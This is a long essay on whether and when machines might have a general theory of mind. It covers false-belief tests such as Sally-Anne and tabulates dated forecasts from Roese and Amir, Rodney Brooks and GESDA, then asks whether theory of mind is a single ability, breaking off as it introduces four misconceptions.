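# When machines might have a general theory of mind: forecasts and obstacles

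## What would it mean for a machine to have a general theory of mind?

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, desires, intentions and knowledge to others, and to use these to predict or explain their behaviour. People use it constantly, mostly without noticing. In an example from the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, a woman searches through her purse, and an onlooker assumes that she wants something, perhaps her phone, and thinks it is in there. The onlooker cannot see the desire or the belief, but infers both to explain the search.

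Theory of mind could also help a machine that works among people. In *Towards Properly Implementing Theory of Mind in AI*, van der Meulen, Verbrugge and van Duijn (2025) describe it as one of the more effective ways humans coordinate, and so as a natural thing to want in an AI system. A general theory of mind is much harder to achieve, because it has to work across people, settings and tasks, including ones nobody prepared the machine for, and not only on set tests.

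### A question about chimpanzees

The term comes from research on apes. Premack and Woodruff (1978) asked whether the chimpanzee has a theory of mind, which they defined as attributing mental states to oneself and others. They called it a theory because mental states can't be observed directly and because inferring them makes predictions possible.

Their subject was Sarah, a fourteen-year-old chimpanzee who had earlier learned a simplified visual language. They showed her four short videos of a person in a cage trying to get bananas that were out of reach. They paused each video near the end and offered her two photographs, one of which showed a solution, such as stepping onto a box. The trainer left the room while she chose, so that he could not give the answer away. Sarah chose correctly on 21 of 24 trials. She made all three mistakes on one problem, in which the person had to take heavy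 cement blocks off a box.

Premack and Woodruff thought that the chimpanzee Sarah had understood what the person wanted and had assumed that he knew how to get it, but they conceded that the experiment could not establish this. Sarah had climbed on things and reached for things all her life, so she might simply have been completing a familiar sequence. Or she might have picked what she would do herself in the cage, which requires some understanding of the person's purpose but not of what he knows. Any test of a machine has the same problem, because a correct prediction does not show how the machine made it.

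### The Sally-Anne task

The philosopher Daniel Dennett and other commentators on the chimpanzee paper saw that a stronger test would need to involve a false belief. Bloom and German (2000), in *Two reasons to abandon the false belief task*, illustrate why with an example. Suppose you know that there is chocolate in a basket, and you watch someone come in looking for food. You expect her to try the basket. You may have attributed a belief to her, or you may just be going by where the chocolate is. As long as her belief is true, both methods give the same prediction. They give different predictions only when she is wrong about where the chocolate is.

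The psychologists Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner turned this idea into a test for children in 1983. Baron-Cohen, Leslie and Frith (1985), in *Does the autistic child have a “theory of mind”?*, made a simpler version for a study of autistic children, which became the standard one. Sally puts a chocolate in her basket and goes away. While she is gone, Anne moves it to a box. The child is then asked where Sally will look for her chocolate when she comes back. The right answer is the basket, even though the chocolate is no longer there. Experimenters usually also ask where the chocolate really is and where it was at the start, to check that the child has followed the story.

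Children usually begin to pass false-belief tasks such as Sally-Anne at about four. *Meta-Analysis of Theory-of-Mind Development* (Wellman, Cross and Watson, 2001) pooled 178 studies of these tasks. At 44 months, children gave the right answer half the time, and a year later about three quarters of the time. Children younger than about 41 months scored below chance because they tended to name the object's real location rather than guess. The age pattern also held up well when experimenters changed the details of the task. Results did not differ significantly between puppets and real people, or between questions about where the character would look and what she would think.

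Failing a false-belief task is harder to interpret than passing it. As Bloom and German point out, a child has to follow a story with two characters, remember two locations, and understand that the question is where Sally *will* look, not where she *should*. Three-year-olds also fail a similar task that involves no beliefs, in which an experimenter photographs a scene, changes the scene, and asks what the photograph shows. So some of them may understand false beliefs but fail because of the task's other demands.

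### Beliefs about beliefs

Beliefs can be about other beliefs, and researchers count the levels. "Ann thinks the café is open" describes a first-order belief, which is enough to predict that Ann will walk to the café. "Bob thinks that Ann thinks the café is open" describes a second-order belief, which explains why Bob, who knows the café is shut, is phoning her.

Children pass second-order false belief tasks one to three years after first-order ones, according to *Five-Year-Olds' Systematic Errors in Second-Order False Belief Tasks* (Arslan, Taatgen and Verbrugge, 2017). In the paper's example, a boy, Murat, puts his chocolate in a drawer and leaves the room. His sister Ayla moves it to the toy box. Murat sees this through the window, but Ayla doesn't notice him. Children are then asked where Ayla thinks Murat will look. The correct answer is the drawer, because Ayla doesn't know that Murat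 saw her move the chocolate.

Arslan and colleagues then changed the story to show how children go wrong. While Murat and Ayla are both out, the mother finds the chocolate and moves it again, to the TV stand. A child who answers "TV stand" is reporting where the chocolate is, while a child who answers "toy box" is reporting where Murat believes it is, without taking Ayla into account. Only 17% of the answers from 72 five- and six-year-olds were right. Of the wrong answers, 65% were of the "toy box" kind and 29% of the "TV stand" kind. Most of the children who failed were reasoning about a mind, but one level short of what the question required. Premack and Woodruff thought that even adults become uncomfortable at about four levels.

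### Theory or simulation

Philosophers and psychologists have two classic accounts of how people understand other minds. In one, people apply general knowledge about how minds work to the case in front of them, for example that someone who wants a thing will look where she believes it to be. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as a Theory*, the philosopher Adam Morton named this view "theory-theory" in 1980, partly as a reminder that it is itself only a theory and not obviously true.

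The rival account holds that people use their own minds as a model. To predict Sally, I imagine having put the chocolate in the basket and not having seen it moved, and I see where I would go. The idea is older, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as Mental Simulation* dates its modern form to 1986, when Robert Gordon and Jane Heal each published a criticism of theory-theory. The account is attractive because someone who can reuse her own decision-making to predict others doesn't need a stock of facts about human psychology.

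The two accounts are more alike than they look. Premack and Woodruff suggested distinguishing them by checking whether the prediction changes with the person. If Sarah chose the same photograph whoever was in the cage, she was probably considering what she would do herself. If her choice varied, she was taking account of the actor. But a careful simulator adjusts for the other person too, and Premack and Woodruff noted that imagining oneself as a three-year-old already requires knowing what a three-year-old knows.

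Simulating another mind takes little extra knowledge when the simulator resembles its target. A robot that has never been tired, embarrassed or late for a flight does not much resemble a hotel guest, so it would need to acquire a good deal of knowledge about people, whichever account is right about humans.

### A hotel robot and a missing key

A service robot delivering towels in a hotel might see a guest put her key in the desk drawer and go down to breakfast, then see a cleaner move the key to the bedside drawer. When the guest returns, the robot sees her searching the desk. This is a real-world version of the Sally-Anne task.

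Suppose the manager asks the robot where the guest thinks her key is, and it answers, "In the desk drawer." Correctly answering a direct question about someone's mental state is explicit theory of mind. Suppose instead that the manager has told the robot to help the guest with whatever she is doing, and it tells her that the key is now by the bed. Using the inference about what she thinks to choose what to do is applied theory of mind, which some papers call functional. A robot could have one without the other. For example, it might answer the manager's question correctly but then help the guest search the drawer instead of telling her where the key is.

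Spontaneous theory of mind is a different ability, and the difficulty lies in noticing that there is a mental state worth thinking about. In this case, nobody has mentioned the guest and the robot's only job is the towels, but it still works out that she is looking in the wrong place, and why.

Human development gives no reason to expect these abilities to arrive together. Bloom and German describe an experiment by Daniela O'Neill with two-year-olds, who are far too young to pass Sally-Anne. Each child saw an experimenter put an attractive toy on a high shelf, sometimes with a parent in the room and sometimes not. When the children later asked the parent for help, they named the toy and gestured towards the shelf more often if the parent had not seen it put there. They were adapting their behaviour to what the parent knew, years before they could have answered a question about it. A machine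 that learns mainly from text could easily acquire the abilities in the opposite order.

A good robot should not reason about minds all the time. Van der Meulen and colleagues argue that people handle most encounters through habit and social scripts, and only think about what someone believes or wants when the script fails. Their example is a colleague who asks you to open a window. You get up and do it, and wonder about his motives only when you notice that he is sitting closer to the window than you are. A robot that analysed every glance in the corridor would waste effort and make mistakes that people avoid.

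### Passing a test and having the ability

If the robot does tell the guest where her key is, it may be following a simple rule its makers gave it: when a guest opens a drawer and her key is somewhere else, announce where the key is. The rule works here, though it contains nothing about what the guest believes. Van der Meulen and colleagues make the point with a person who holds a door for a colleague. Someone watching couldn't tell whether he has thought about what the colleague wants or just always holds doors.

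One way to test whether the robot tracks the guest's beliefs or follows a rule is to change the case so that she sees the cleaner move the key and then searches the desk for a pen. A robot that tracks her beliefs won't mention the key, but one that follows the rule will still tell her where it is.

Psychologists call this the gap between performance, which is success on a particular test, and competence, which is the broad ability that such success would indicate in a person. With children, the usual worry is that a test hides competence, and Wellman and colleagues describe a long run of studies arguing that young children fail various tasks because the tests are confusing or demanding. Bloom and German accordingly treat a failed false-belief task as weak evidence about a child's competence and a passed one as strong evidence. This is reasonable because a child's success carries over to puppets,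 real people and differently worded questions. A machine's success may not carry over in the same way, and researchers still dispute what language models' results on such tasks show.

The robot's range matters as much as its method. A robot that really tracks beliefs, but only about mislaid objects in hotel rooms, has a narrow ability. Van der Meulen and colleagues imagine a care robot that must find out what a patient wants, realise that he has shifted to the right because he is trying to reach something, and work with him so that he takes the correct medicine, while allowing for the chance that he is lying about having taken it. Even tests for young children cover much more than false belief. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science entry describes a widely used set that runs from understanding that people want different things to understanding that someone can feel one emotion and display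 another. A machine with a general theory of mind would handle all of this, even with unfamiliar people in an unfamiliar building. Researchers disagree about whether these skills form a single ability.

### What theory of mind does not include

The definition does not require the robot to be conscious. The robot has to work out that the guest believes something false and use that knowledge. Even a perfect score on every test described here would not show whether the robot has subjective experience. Nor would a machine's attributing mental states to itself, since a system can represent itself as wanting something without feeling a want.

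Empathy, meaning sharing or caring about what another person feels, is also separate. The robot can know that the guest is worried about missing her train and feel nothing about it. A con artist needs an excellent theory of mind, but sympathy for the victim would get in the way. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, theory of mind affects children's lying and deception as well as their friendships. So a forecast of when machines will be able to work out what people think implies nothing about when, or whether, they will be conscious or kind.

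### What a usable forecast needs

Two people who both accept the prediction "By 2035, AI will have theory of mind" could disagree completely about whether it had come true. One would be satisfied by a chatbot that solves the Sally-Anne story, while the other would require a robot that, while delivering towels, notices that a guest is confused.

A usable forecast therefore specifies whether the ability is explicit, applied or spontaneous, and whether it is narrow or general. It also gives a date, or a probability that the ability will exist by some date, and a resolution criterion, which is an observation that decides whether the forecast has come true. An invented example is a 60% probability that, by the end of 2032, a hotel robot on general sale will respond correctly in 90 out of 100 staged incidents, in hotels its makers have never seen and with no instruction to watch the guests. Some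 of the incidents should involve guests who are not mistaken about anything, so that a robot that only announces where keys are would fail.

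## What dates have been given, and how have they held up?

Few people have given a date for machine theory of mind. The best-known dates have no stated probability and no agreed test of whether they have come true, and most rest on the judgement of one or two authors. The main ones come from a psychologist and an AI researcher who looked fifty years ahead in 2009, from the roboticist Rodney Brooks in 2018, and from GESDA, a Swiss foundation that gathers researchers' expectations about science.

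The AI researcher Arend Hintze and the inventor Ray Kurzweil are also often cited. In 2016 Hintze sorted AI into a series of increasingly advanced types, including one with theory of mind, which machines had yet to reach. He gave no dates, so there is no timing to check. Kurzweil has long named 2029 as the year in which computers will match human intelligence, including emotional intelligence. His forecast is about AI as a whole, with understanding people as one part of it, and the date is still about three years away.

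### Roese and Amir's fifty years

In *Speculations on human-android interaction in the near and distant future* (2009), psychologist Neal Roese and AI researcher Eyal Amir speculated about how sophisticated androids would be fifty years later. They defined an android as a robot designed to look and act exactly like a person. They reviewed the robotics technology then under development and used psychological research to identify the obstacles to building an android that nobody could tell from a human.

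Their predictions, as the article's press release summarised them, should be judged separately. They expected human-like speech and the ability to answer questions from written text within the fifty years, and both arrived more than thirty years early. Brooks (2026), who is hard to impress, accepts in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* that people can now talk aloud to ChatGPT and that its conversation doesn't fall into recognisable patterns. ChatGPT is not an android, but a robot can use the same software.

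Roese and Amir also expected gaps in language and visual understanding to remain in 2060. Nobody can confirm this until then, but it could be proved wrong sooner if the gaps close. The prediction already looks doubtful for language but safer for vision, at least in robots for now. According to GESDA's *Robotics and Embodied Intelligence*, robots still struggle to fold clothes or find their way through crowded spaces, and both tasks depend partly on seeing well. The prediction is also easy to satisfy, because Roese and Amir didn't say how large the gaps would be, so even a tiny one would count.

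Finally, they called theory of mind the hardest part. That will prove right if theory of mind arrives after everything else an android needs. Articulated robot hands, at least, could plausibly come later, since Brooks reports very slow progress on them. Some researchers also credit language models with theory of mind already. If those researchers are right, theory of mind arrived before good hands did, and the claim was wrong.

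In *Human-Robot Relationships*, a *Scientific American* podcast about the article, Nicholson describes something close to a test. A passenger dealing with an airline agent about a cancelled flight can't tell whether the agent is a person or an android. The quickest way to find out may be to say something highly emotional and watch the reaction, because a grasp of human emotion might forever distinguish people from androids. The idea has held up poorly, because a chatbot can now answer an angry customer with fluent sympathy, while a tired human agent may read from a script. Neither reaction shows whether the agent has worked out why the passenger is angry.

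### Brooks's dog and six-year-old

On 1 January 2018, Brooks published a long list of dated predictions on his blog and promised to answer for them until 2050. He had followed AI and robotics professionally for 42 years. He used three labels. "BY" a year means he expects something to happen by then, "NET" means no earlier than that year, and "NIML" means "not in my lifetime", which he defined as not until after 1 January 2050, when he will be 95.

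Two of his predictions concern the understanding of people. He predicted that a robot that "seems as intelligent, as attentive, and as faithful, as a dog" would come no earlier than 2048. He added that this is much harder than most people imagine, and that many think we are already there. The second prediction is about a robot with any real idea of its own existence, or of the existence of humans "in the way that a six year old understands humans". He marked it NIML ("not in my lifetime"), meaning not before 2050. This is a bolder claim than it looks, because a robot with either kind of understanding before then would prove him wrong.

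A dog-like robot would need some applied theory of mind, or a good imitation of it, to notice what its owner is attending to and wants, though nobody would expect it to answer questions about her beliefs. The six-year-old is a higher bar, but still modest by adult standards. Children of that age usually pass the Sally-Anne task but often fail second-order tasks. So even the robot Brooks expects only after 2050 might still get confused about what one person thinks another thinks.

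He reasoned from technology in general, sorting ideas by how much already exists. Electric cars are relatively easy because carmakers have mass-produced wheels, brakes and windscreen wipers for a century, and most of the car need not change. A passenger hyperloop, which would shoot capsules through a sealed tube, is hard because nobody had demonstrated anything close to one. By his rule, something not yet shown in a laboratory is a long, long way off, and something shown only as a prototype is still a long way off. A thing might happen before too long only if versions are already in wide use and the remaining work is mostly refinement.

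He then added time for adoption. His example was IPv6, the newer system of internet addresses. Engineers had defined it by 1996 and no technical obstacle prevented its use, yet at the end of 2017 its share of traffic ranged from under 2% to just over 20%, depending on the category. He admitted that his own methods would have led him to expect it everywhere by about 2010.

These are decent reasons to expect a long wait, but Brooks gives no calculation that favours 2048 over 2038 or 2070. The other date, 2050, comes from his age. He also wrote that AI was less than 1% of the way to human-level intelligence and physical capability, then said that he had made the percentage up and could not justify it. Both dates are best read as an experienced engineer's judgement that the wait will last decades.

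A reader named Tony commented that Brooks had the order wrong. Brooks had predicted skilled robot hands for 2030 and a robot that seems like a dog for 2048, but Tony argued that dog-level intelligence evolved many millions of years before skilled hands and needs much less neural machinery. He thought a dog's attentiveness and fidelity were not too hard to copy, particularly because the robot would only have to seem attentive and faithful, which would let developers take shortcuts. He thought people could have a pet-like social experience with robots within five years.

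Brooks replied that dogs are themselves remarkably dexterous, with paws and mouth, and that two "no earlier than" dates don't specify an order. His first point answers part of the objection, since a convincing dog needs a body, but it does less to explain why attentiveness should take thirty years. The deadline for Tony's forecast passed in early 2023, but the forecast is almost impossible to grade. Robot pets have been on sale since the 1990s, so a generous judge could say it had come true before he made it, while one who wanted a robot that notices when its owner is upset, and why, could say it still hasn't.

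### What a "no earlier than" date can and cannot show

A "no earlier than" forecast is wrong only if the event happens before the given date. Brooks will have been right about 2048 if a robot that seems as attentive as a dog first appears in 2049, in 2300 or never. The forecast doesn't estimate when that will happen. For some of his other predictions he gave a window, such as "no earlier than 2030, by 2040" for dexterous hands, so they would also be wrong if the event happened too late. He gave no window in his dog and six-year-old forecasts.

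So the years since 2018 support Brooks less than they seem to. Suppose that in 2018 another forecaster had given even odds that a dog-like robot would exist by the end of 2026, while Brooks gave it practically no chance. If Brooks is right that no such robot has appeared, he had given that outcome a probability of about 1 and the rival had given it 0.5. Someone who trusted the two equally in 2018 should now favour Brooks by only two to one.

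If the rival had instead expected the robot in 2035, they would also have given a probability of about 1 to there being no such robot by 2026, so the odds between the two would stay about the same. Nearly nine years without the robot count against people who expected quick success, but give almost no reason to prefer 2048 to 2035. The years from about 2030 onwards will be much more informative.

### Brooks's own reviews

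In January 2026, Brooks judged that his 2018 predictions had held up pretty well and that overall he had been a little too optimistic. In August, in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (Brooks, 2026), he cut the list to the 19 predictions that remained, seven of them in robotics and AI. The predictions about the dog and the six-year-old are both still open, and neither review comments on them.

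In a third prediction from 2018, Brooks expected a conversational agent that carries long-term context and doesn't easily fall into repeated patterns to appear in the laboratory no earlier than 2023 and in general use in 2025. He now considers this too optimistic. Language models dealt with the repetition, but in his view they still lack a lasting memory beyond the text of the current conversation. He thinks they will need some record of past episodes, and probably continuous updating, before there is a coherent agent that talks as though it understood "the flow of human worlds, emotions, and expectations".

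That verdict is debatable, because some chatbots now keep notes on a user between conversations, and a more lenient judge might count this as long-term context. Brooks wants something closer to a colleague's understanding of what was true yesterday, what has changed since, and what people will therefore expect today. He thinks machines looking after vulnerable people will need this kind of understanding. For example, a care robot that forgot overnight that its patient had quarrelled with her son would misread her mood at breakfast.

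Brooks, one of whose companies has put 55 million cleaning robots into real homes, describes most humanoid robot demonstrations as theatre. The robots dance and somersault on hard floors, after practising for exactly those conditions. The "homes" in promotional films are sets with wide, clear walkways and, he points out, no people around. He was writing about navigation, but a robot filmed in an empty house can't show any understanding of people either.

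Liu, John and Dahiya (2025), in *Cognizant and Socially Aware Robotics*, also found that it was still a big challenge to make a robot do even certain tasks safely, without human help, in a changing and unstructured environment. Humanlike intelligence, emotion and awareness of the world were further off. The paper also cites the roboticist Hans Moravec, who tied robots' abilities to computing power and estimated that 20 billion instructions a second would be enough for simple tasks and 100 trillion for abstraction and generalisation. Anyone can check when computers reach these thresholds. Large computers passed the higher one years ago, but this did not make robots socially aware, so raw computing power looks like a poor basis for predicting a date.

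Brooks has a commercial interest in this question. His company, Robust.AI, sells wheeled warehouse robots, which he compares favourably with other firms' products. Anyone nearby can grab one and push it where it should go, so the robot has little need to work out what people want. His success with that design might well lead him to underrate robots that do work this out. But he has earned some trust by publishing his predictions, leaving their wording unchanged, and admitting errors such as the one about the conversational agent.

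### Hidden human help

Early in 2025 Brooks added a verdict, "hemming and hawing", for something that appears to have arrived sooner than he predicted but isn't what its promoters had promised. His main example is Waymo, which runs taxis with nobody in the driver's seat. He writes that three groups of people support the cars: customer agents, separate staff who can send commands such as telling a car to stop trying to turn right, and gig workers who go out to shut doors that passengers have left open. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars sent remote staff requests for confirmation at dark traffic lights. The requests piled up, and stationary cars blocked junctions.

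The same thing could easily happen with theory of mind. A hotel robot might stop beside a guest who is searching the wrong drawer and tell her where her key is. The guest would think the robot had understood the situation, when in fact a remote operator had understood it by watching through the robot's camera and had typed the sentence. Any fair test of a service robot would have to rule out this kind of help.

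The category also gives Brooks a way to avoid losing, because he judges his own forecasts and can dismiss a failure by saying "that isn't what people meant." So far he has not abused this. He decided to count services with remote helpers when judging his prediction about driverless taxis in fifty American cities, which made it easier to prove him wrong. He may find it harder to object to a result on the dog prediction, since he wrote "seems" into the target. If most owners came to feel that their robot was as attentive as a dog, he would have to dispute the meaning of "seems" to reject the result.

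### An eight-year-old's social understanding

Later in 2018, in *Steps Toward Super Intelligence IV, Things to Work on Now*, Brooks set AI researchers four goals: the object recognition of a two-year-old, the language understanding of a four-year-old, the manual dexterity of a six-year-old and the social understanding of an eight-year-old. He gave no dates for any of them.

By eight, he writes, children can put into words their own and other people's beliefs, desires and intentions, at least about concrete things. They can also explain how their beliefs differ from someone else's, and he describes a version of the false-belief task as a test of this. But he wants much more than a pass on that task, which most children manage years earlier. People infer what someone is trying to do from her actions, notice what she doesn't know, and point or say "over there", even to strangers. In this report's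 terms, this is applied and often spontaneous theory of mind.

The goal covers AI systems with or without a body, whereas Brooks's dated predictions are about robots. A program without a body could therefore reach an eight-year-old's social understanding tomorrow without contradicting the forecast he marked NIML. Anyone who quotes Brooks as saying that AI won't understand people before 2050 confuses the goal with the forecast.

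He refused to define the goal by a test. He argued that competitions lead to groupthink and to a lot of effort spent on gaming the rules, and he thought this had happened to the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass as human in conversation. He cared about competence, not performance. The judges, in his view, should be generally informed people who have spent a long time with both the system and children of the right age. He compared their judgment to the way most people recognise art or pornography without a formal definition.

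There is a good case for judging a system by months of ordinary contact. A false-belief story is short and has a known answer, so a developer can train a system on thousands like it, while months of contact are much harder to prepare for. But informed people may disagree after any amount of contact, since one may be charmed by the system and another determined not to be. The goal can guide research, but nobody could settle a bet with it unless it specified a number of judges, a length of time and a rule for settling disagreements.

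### GESDA's horizons

The Science Breakthrough Radar from GESDA, the Geneva Science and Diplomacy Anticipator, describes the advances that researchers expect in 5, 10 and 25 years. GESDA's *Human-robot interaction*, as it appeared online in March 2026, forecasts that in ten years autonomous robots will have a rudimentary ability to tell what people intend and adjust their behaviour to it. They will also know simple manners, such as taking turns in conversation. In 25 years, they will have sophisticated social intelligence and self-awareness, and will be able to understand and respond to human emotions. Counting from 2026, these forecasts are for 2036 and 2051.

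GESDA rewrote the page later in the year and made its forecasts more cautious. The newer text mentions RoboCup 2026, the robot football tournament, so it dates from after the March version. It forecasts that in ten years robots "may acquire" a basic capacity to adjust to people's intentions, relationships and social setting. The 25-year forecast is that humans and robots "might" work together across many environments, and it no longer includes sophisticated social intelligence. GESDA now calls social intelligence in robots, and the ability to predict what people will do, a distant goal.

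One figure on the new page is hard to reconcile with a distant goal. Researchers expect the major breakthroughs in robot hardware to take another 15 years, and GESDA adds that human-robot interaction will mature twice as fast, which would mean seven or eight years. Perhaps "mature" refers to easier parts of the field, such as talking to a robot in ordinary language or having it hand over a tool.

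GESDA draws on more people than Roese and Amir or Brooks did, but its *About the Science Breakthrough Radar* (2026) warns that its trends "are not absolute predictions" and may develop in unforeseen ways. GESDA's *How to read the Radar* explains that the imaginings and aspirations of research communities offer a glimpse of possible futures. A researcher who hopes for a breakthrough by 2036 will usually expect it later. The judgement may also lean towards one school, because the committee's chair, Minoru Asada, helped to found cognitive developmental robotics, which studies how a robot might develop a mind in stages, as a child does. The new text repeatedly describes that field's questions as the ones still unsolved.

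The horizons are hard to grade for two reasons. GESDA updates the Radar annually, so a forecast can remain "ten years" while the target date moves. "Rudimentary" also has no defined threshold. A robot that steps aside when a person walks towards a door might already qualify, or it might just be following a rule about doors.

GESDA's original 25-year horizon and Brooks's forecast are compatible, although the first sounds optimistic and the second pessimistic. GESDA put socially sophisticated robots at about 2051, and Brooks said that a robot with a six-year-old's understanding of people would not exist before 2050. They could both be right if the robots arrived in 2050 or 2051. I would not read much into the agreement, because 25 years is a round number and Brooks's date is tied to his ninety-fifth birthday.

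### What consumers expect

Surveys could in principle draw on the judgement of hundreds of people instead of one author. For *The future is now?*, Zhu, Lin and Liu asked 486 consumers in China in August and September 2022 whether human-like service robots can grasp how humans perceive things, see things from a human point of view, and understand people's mental states. Respondents answered once for the robots of 2022 and once for those of the future, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

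The average was 2.85 for existing robots and 3.98 for future ones. But Zhu and colleagues did not ask when, so a respondent thinking of 2025 and one thinking of 2100 could give the same answer. The sample was also young, with an average age of 31, and well educated. Everyone first read an introduction that showed robots at work and said that companies were testing more intelligent ones. The survey records a widespread expectation that service robots will come to understand people, but it gives no date that can be checked.

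The 2.85 figure is close to the middle of the scale, though service robots at the time mostly carried dishes and greeted visitors. Many respondents were evidently ready to credit those machines with some understanding of minds. This is a reason for caution about any forecast, like Brooks's dog, that depends on how a robot seems to the people around it.

### The forecasts side by side

The table leaves out Hintze's ladder and the consumer survey, which have no dates, and Kurzweil's 2029 forecast, which is about AI in general. It includes Brooks's undated goal because people easily confuse it with his dated predictions.

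| Forecast | Target | Date | Resolution criterion | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roese and Amir, 2009 | Human-like speech, and answering questions from text | Within 50 years | Ordinary judgement of the ability | Came true early in the period |
| Roese and Amir, 2009 | Gaps in language and visual understanding remain | 2060 | Any remaining gap, of whatever size | Open; doubtful for language |
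| Roese and Amir, 2009 | Theory of mind is the hardest part of an android | None | Which ability arrives last | Undecided |
| Brooks, 2018 | Conversational agent with long-term context and no repeated patterns | Laboratory no earlier than 2023; in use 2025 | Brooks's own review | Half met; Brooks says he was too optimistic |
| Tony, a reader of Brooks's blog, 2018 | Pet-like social experience with robots | Within five years | None | Date passed; the result depends on the judge |
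| Brooks, 2018 | Robot that seems as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog | No earlier than 2048 | Brooks's own review | Open; only early arrival could refute it |
| Brooks, 2018 | Robot with a real idea of its own existence, or a six-year-old's understanding of humans | Not before 2050 | Brooks's own review | Open; only early arrival could refute it |
| Brooks, 2018 (a goal) | Social understanding of an eight-year-old | None | Informed people's judgement after long contact | No date to grade |
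| GESDA, early 2026 | Rudimentary understanding of human intentions | About 2036 | None | Open; GESDA now writes only that robots "may acquire" it |
| GESDA, early 2026 | Sophisticated social intelligence and self-awareness | About 2051 | None | Dropped from the later text |

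## Is theory of mind one ability that a forecast could be about?

The forecasters in the table did not all predict the same thing. Roese and Amir wrote about theory of mind, Brooks about a six-year-old's understanding of humans, and GESDA about recognising what people intend. Comparing their dates makes sense if these are different names for one ability. But if theory of mind is a loose collection of skills, the question of when machines will have it may have no single answer.

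The argument that the question has no single answer rests on three premises:

1. An ability has a single arrival date only if the skills that make it up arrive at about the same time.
2. In people, the skills that go under the name "theory of mind" are only loosely related.
3. Skills that are loosely related in people will arrive at different times in machines.

Psychologists still disagree about whether theory of mind is a single ability in people. In their editorial for the research collection *Theory of mind in relation to other cognitive abilities, volume II*, Dowker and Frye (2025) write that there is much debate about this and about how to define theory of mind.

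### How well the human tests agree

If theory of mind were one ability, people who did well on one test of it should do well on the others. Psychologists check this with a correlation, which is 1 if two sets of scores rise and fall together perfectly and 0 if there is no such link. Warnell and Redcay (2019), in *Minimal coherence among varied theory of mind measures in childhood and adulthood*, gave a varied set of tests to preschoolers, school-aged children and adults. The correlations were minimal in all three groups, and among the adults they ranged from −0.115 to 0.125. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that two sets of scores have in common, which was less than 2% for even the most closely linked tests among adults.

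Montgomery, Tompkins and Feng (2024), in *The theory of mind construct in adulthood*, chose their tests to check a particular theory, whereas Warnell and Redcay had chosen theirs for variety. They gave five measures to 207 American students. The students answered true-or-false questions about nested beliefs, explained why characters in a test called Strange Stories had said something ironic or untrue, picked words to match photographs of people's eyes, described short films of moving triangles, and rated their own ability to see things from other people's point of view. The highest correlation was 0.27, between Strange Stories and the nested-belief questions. The eyes test did not correlate above 0.11 with any other measure. Gernsbacher and Yergeau (2019), in *Empirical Failures of the Claim That Autistic People Lack a Theory of Mind*, report an average correlation of only 0.089 between the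 eyes test and Strange Stories across 27 samples.

Some of this weakness comes from the tests. If the questions within a test correlate poorly with each other, the test can't correlate strongly with anything else. In Montgomery and colleagues' sample, the reliability of Strange Stories was 0.48 and that of the nested-belief questions was 0.69, where 1 is perfect. The standard correction divides the correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities, which raises it from 0.27 to about 0.47. That is a moderate correlation, but for two measures of a single ability it should be much closer to 1.

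Yeung, Apperly and Devine (2024), in *Measures of individual differences in adult theory of mind*, reviewed 273 studies that used 75 measures. Of the 93 correlations between tests that they could extract, 63 were above 0.19. That is a low threshold, since at 0.19 scores on one test account for less than 4% of the variation in scores on the other. When a study gave several figures for the same pair of tests, they also counted the highest. Correcting for unreliability made little difference, raising the number of correlations above 0.19 from 18 to 21 out of 27 among the eight most popular tests.

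However, about half of the tests with usable scores were too easy for adults. When nearly everyone scores close to the maximum, scores vary little, so a real correlation between tests may not show up. Yeung and colleagues also point to studies of children and adolescents that found a single common factor behind several tests.

A high correlation can also be misleading. In *Predictive context biases binocular rivalry in children and adults*, a study of 54 adults and 35 children, scores on the eyes test and Strange Stories correlated at 0.42. But the eyes test correlated almost as strongly, at 0.35, with control stories about physical events, so general ability or the mixture of ages could explain much of the correlation between the first two tests. Overall, the skills seem to be loosely related in people, though probably more closely than the 2019 figures suggest.

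### Tests that need no mind-reading

The tests might also disagree because some of them don't measure theory of mind. In *What Do Theory-of-Mind Tasks Actually Measure?*, Quesque and Rossetti (2020) argued that most of the classic tests can be passed without representing another person's mental state, and some without representing any mental state. They held that a proper test must require the participant to represent what someone else thinks or sees, and to do so even when it conflicts with reality or with the participant's own view.

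False-belief tasks and Strange Stories meet both conditions. Quesque and Rossetti thought the eyes test and the triangle films did not, because people could pass them by recognising and sorting what they see. For example, someone can learn to match a certain narrowing of the eyes with the word "suspicious", just as she can learn to match a leaf with a tree.

This weakens the argument that theory of mind is not one ability. If the eyes test measures how well people recognize expressions, its poor agreement with false-belief tasks is not evidence either way. The problem is large because 149 of the 273 studies in Yeung and colleagues' review used the eyes test.

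Montgomery and colleagues' results only partly fit this account. The two tests that meet both conditions had the strongest link. But the triangle films grouped with them, which Quesque and Rossetti would not have expected, and the questionnaire on seeing other points of view did not group with them. The questionnaire is weak evidence either way, since people may be poor judges of their own skill.

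A forecaster could adopt the narrow definition, which would make the target more unified but less useful. A hotel robot, for example, needs to recognise a worried face whether or not psychologists count this as theory of mind.

### From people to machines

The argument's weakest step is its inference from people to machines. Correlations among adults describe differences between people who already have the ability. Nearly all adults understand what beliefs and desires are, and Montgomery and colleagues attribute the variation between them to fluency and sensitivity to subtle cues. Skills could therefore correlate weakly among adults and still emerge together. For example, parking and motorway driving skills might be almost unrelated among licensed drivers, even though most of them learned both in the same few months.

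Children are better evidence because they are still acquiring the skills. They acquire them years apart, so the age at which they get theory of mind depends on which skill is meant. Yeung and colleagues cite a study in which only half of children aged six to seven and a half passed a task about someone hiding an emotion. Half of children pass false-belief tasks at least two years earlier. The order also varies. According to van der Meulen and colleagues, children in Iran and China tend to understand differences in knowledge before differences in belief.

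Machines could easily be more uneven than children. *Mindreading quality versus quantity* (Pomareda, Devine and Apperly, 2024), a study of adults, separates how motivated people are to think about minds from how well their answers fit the situation, and argues that existing tests mix the two up. A chatbot might constantly speculate about its users' feelings and often be wrong, while a robot might be right whenever its manager asks what someone is feeling but never think about it otherwise.

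### Four misconceptions about building it

Van der Meulen and colleagues compared how AI researchers use the term "theory of mind" with findings from psychology, linguistics and neuroscience. They described four misconceptions, which they deliberately exaggerated and then qualified.

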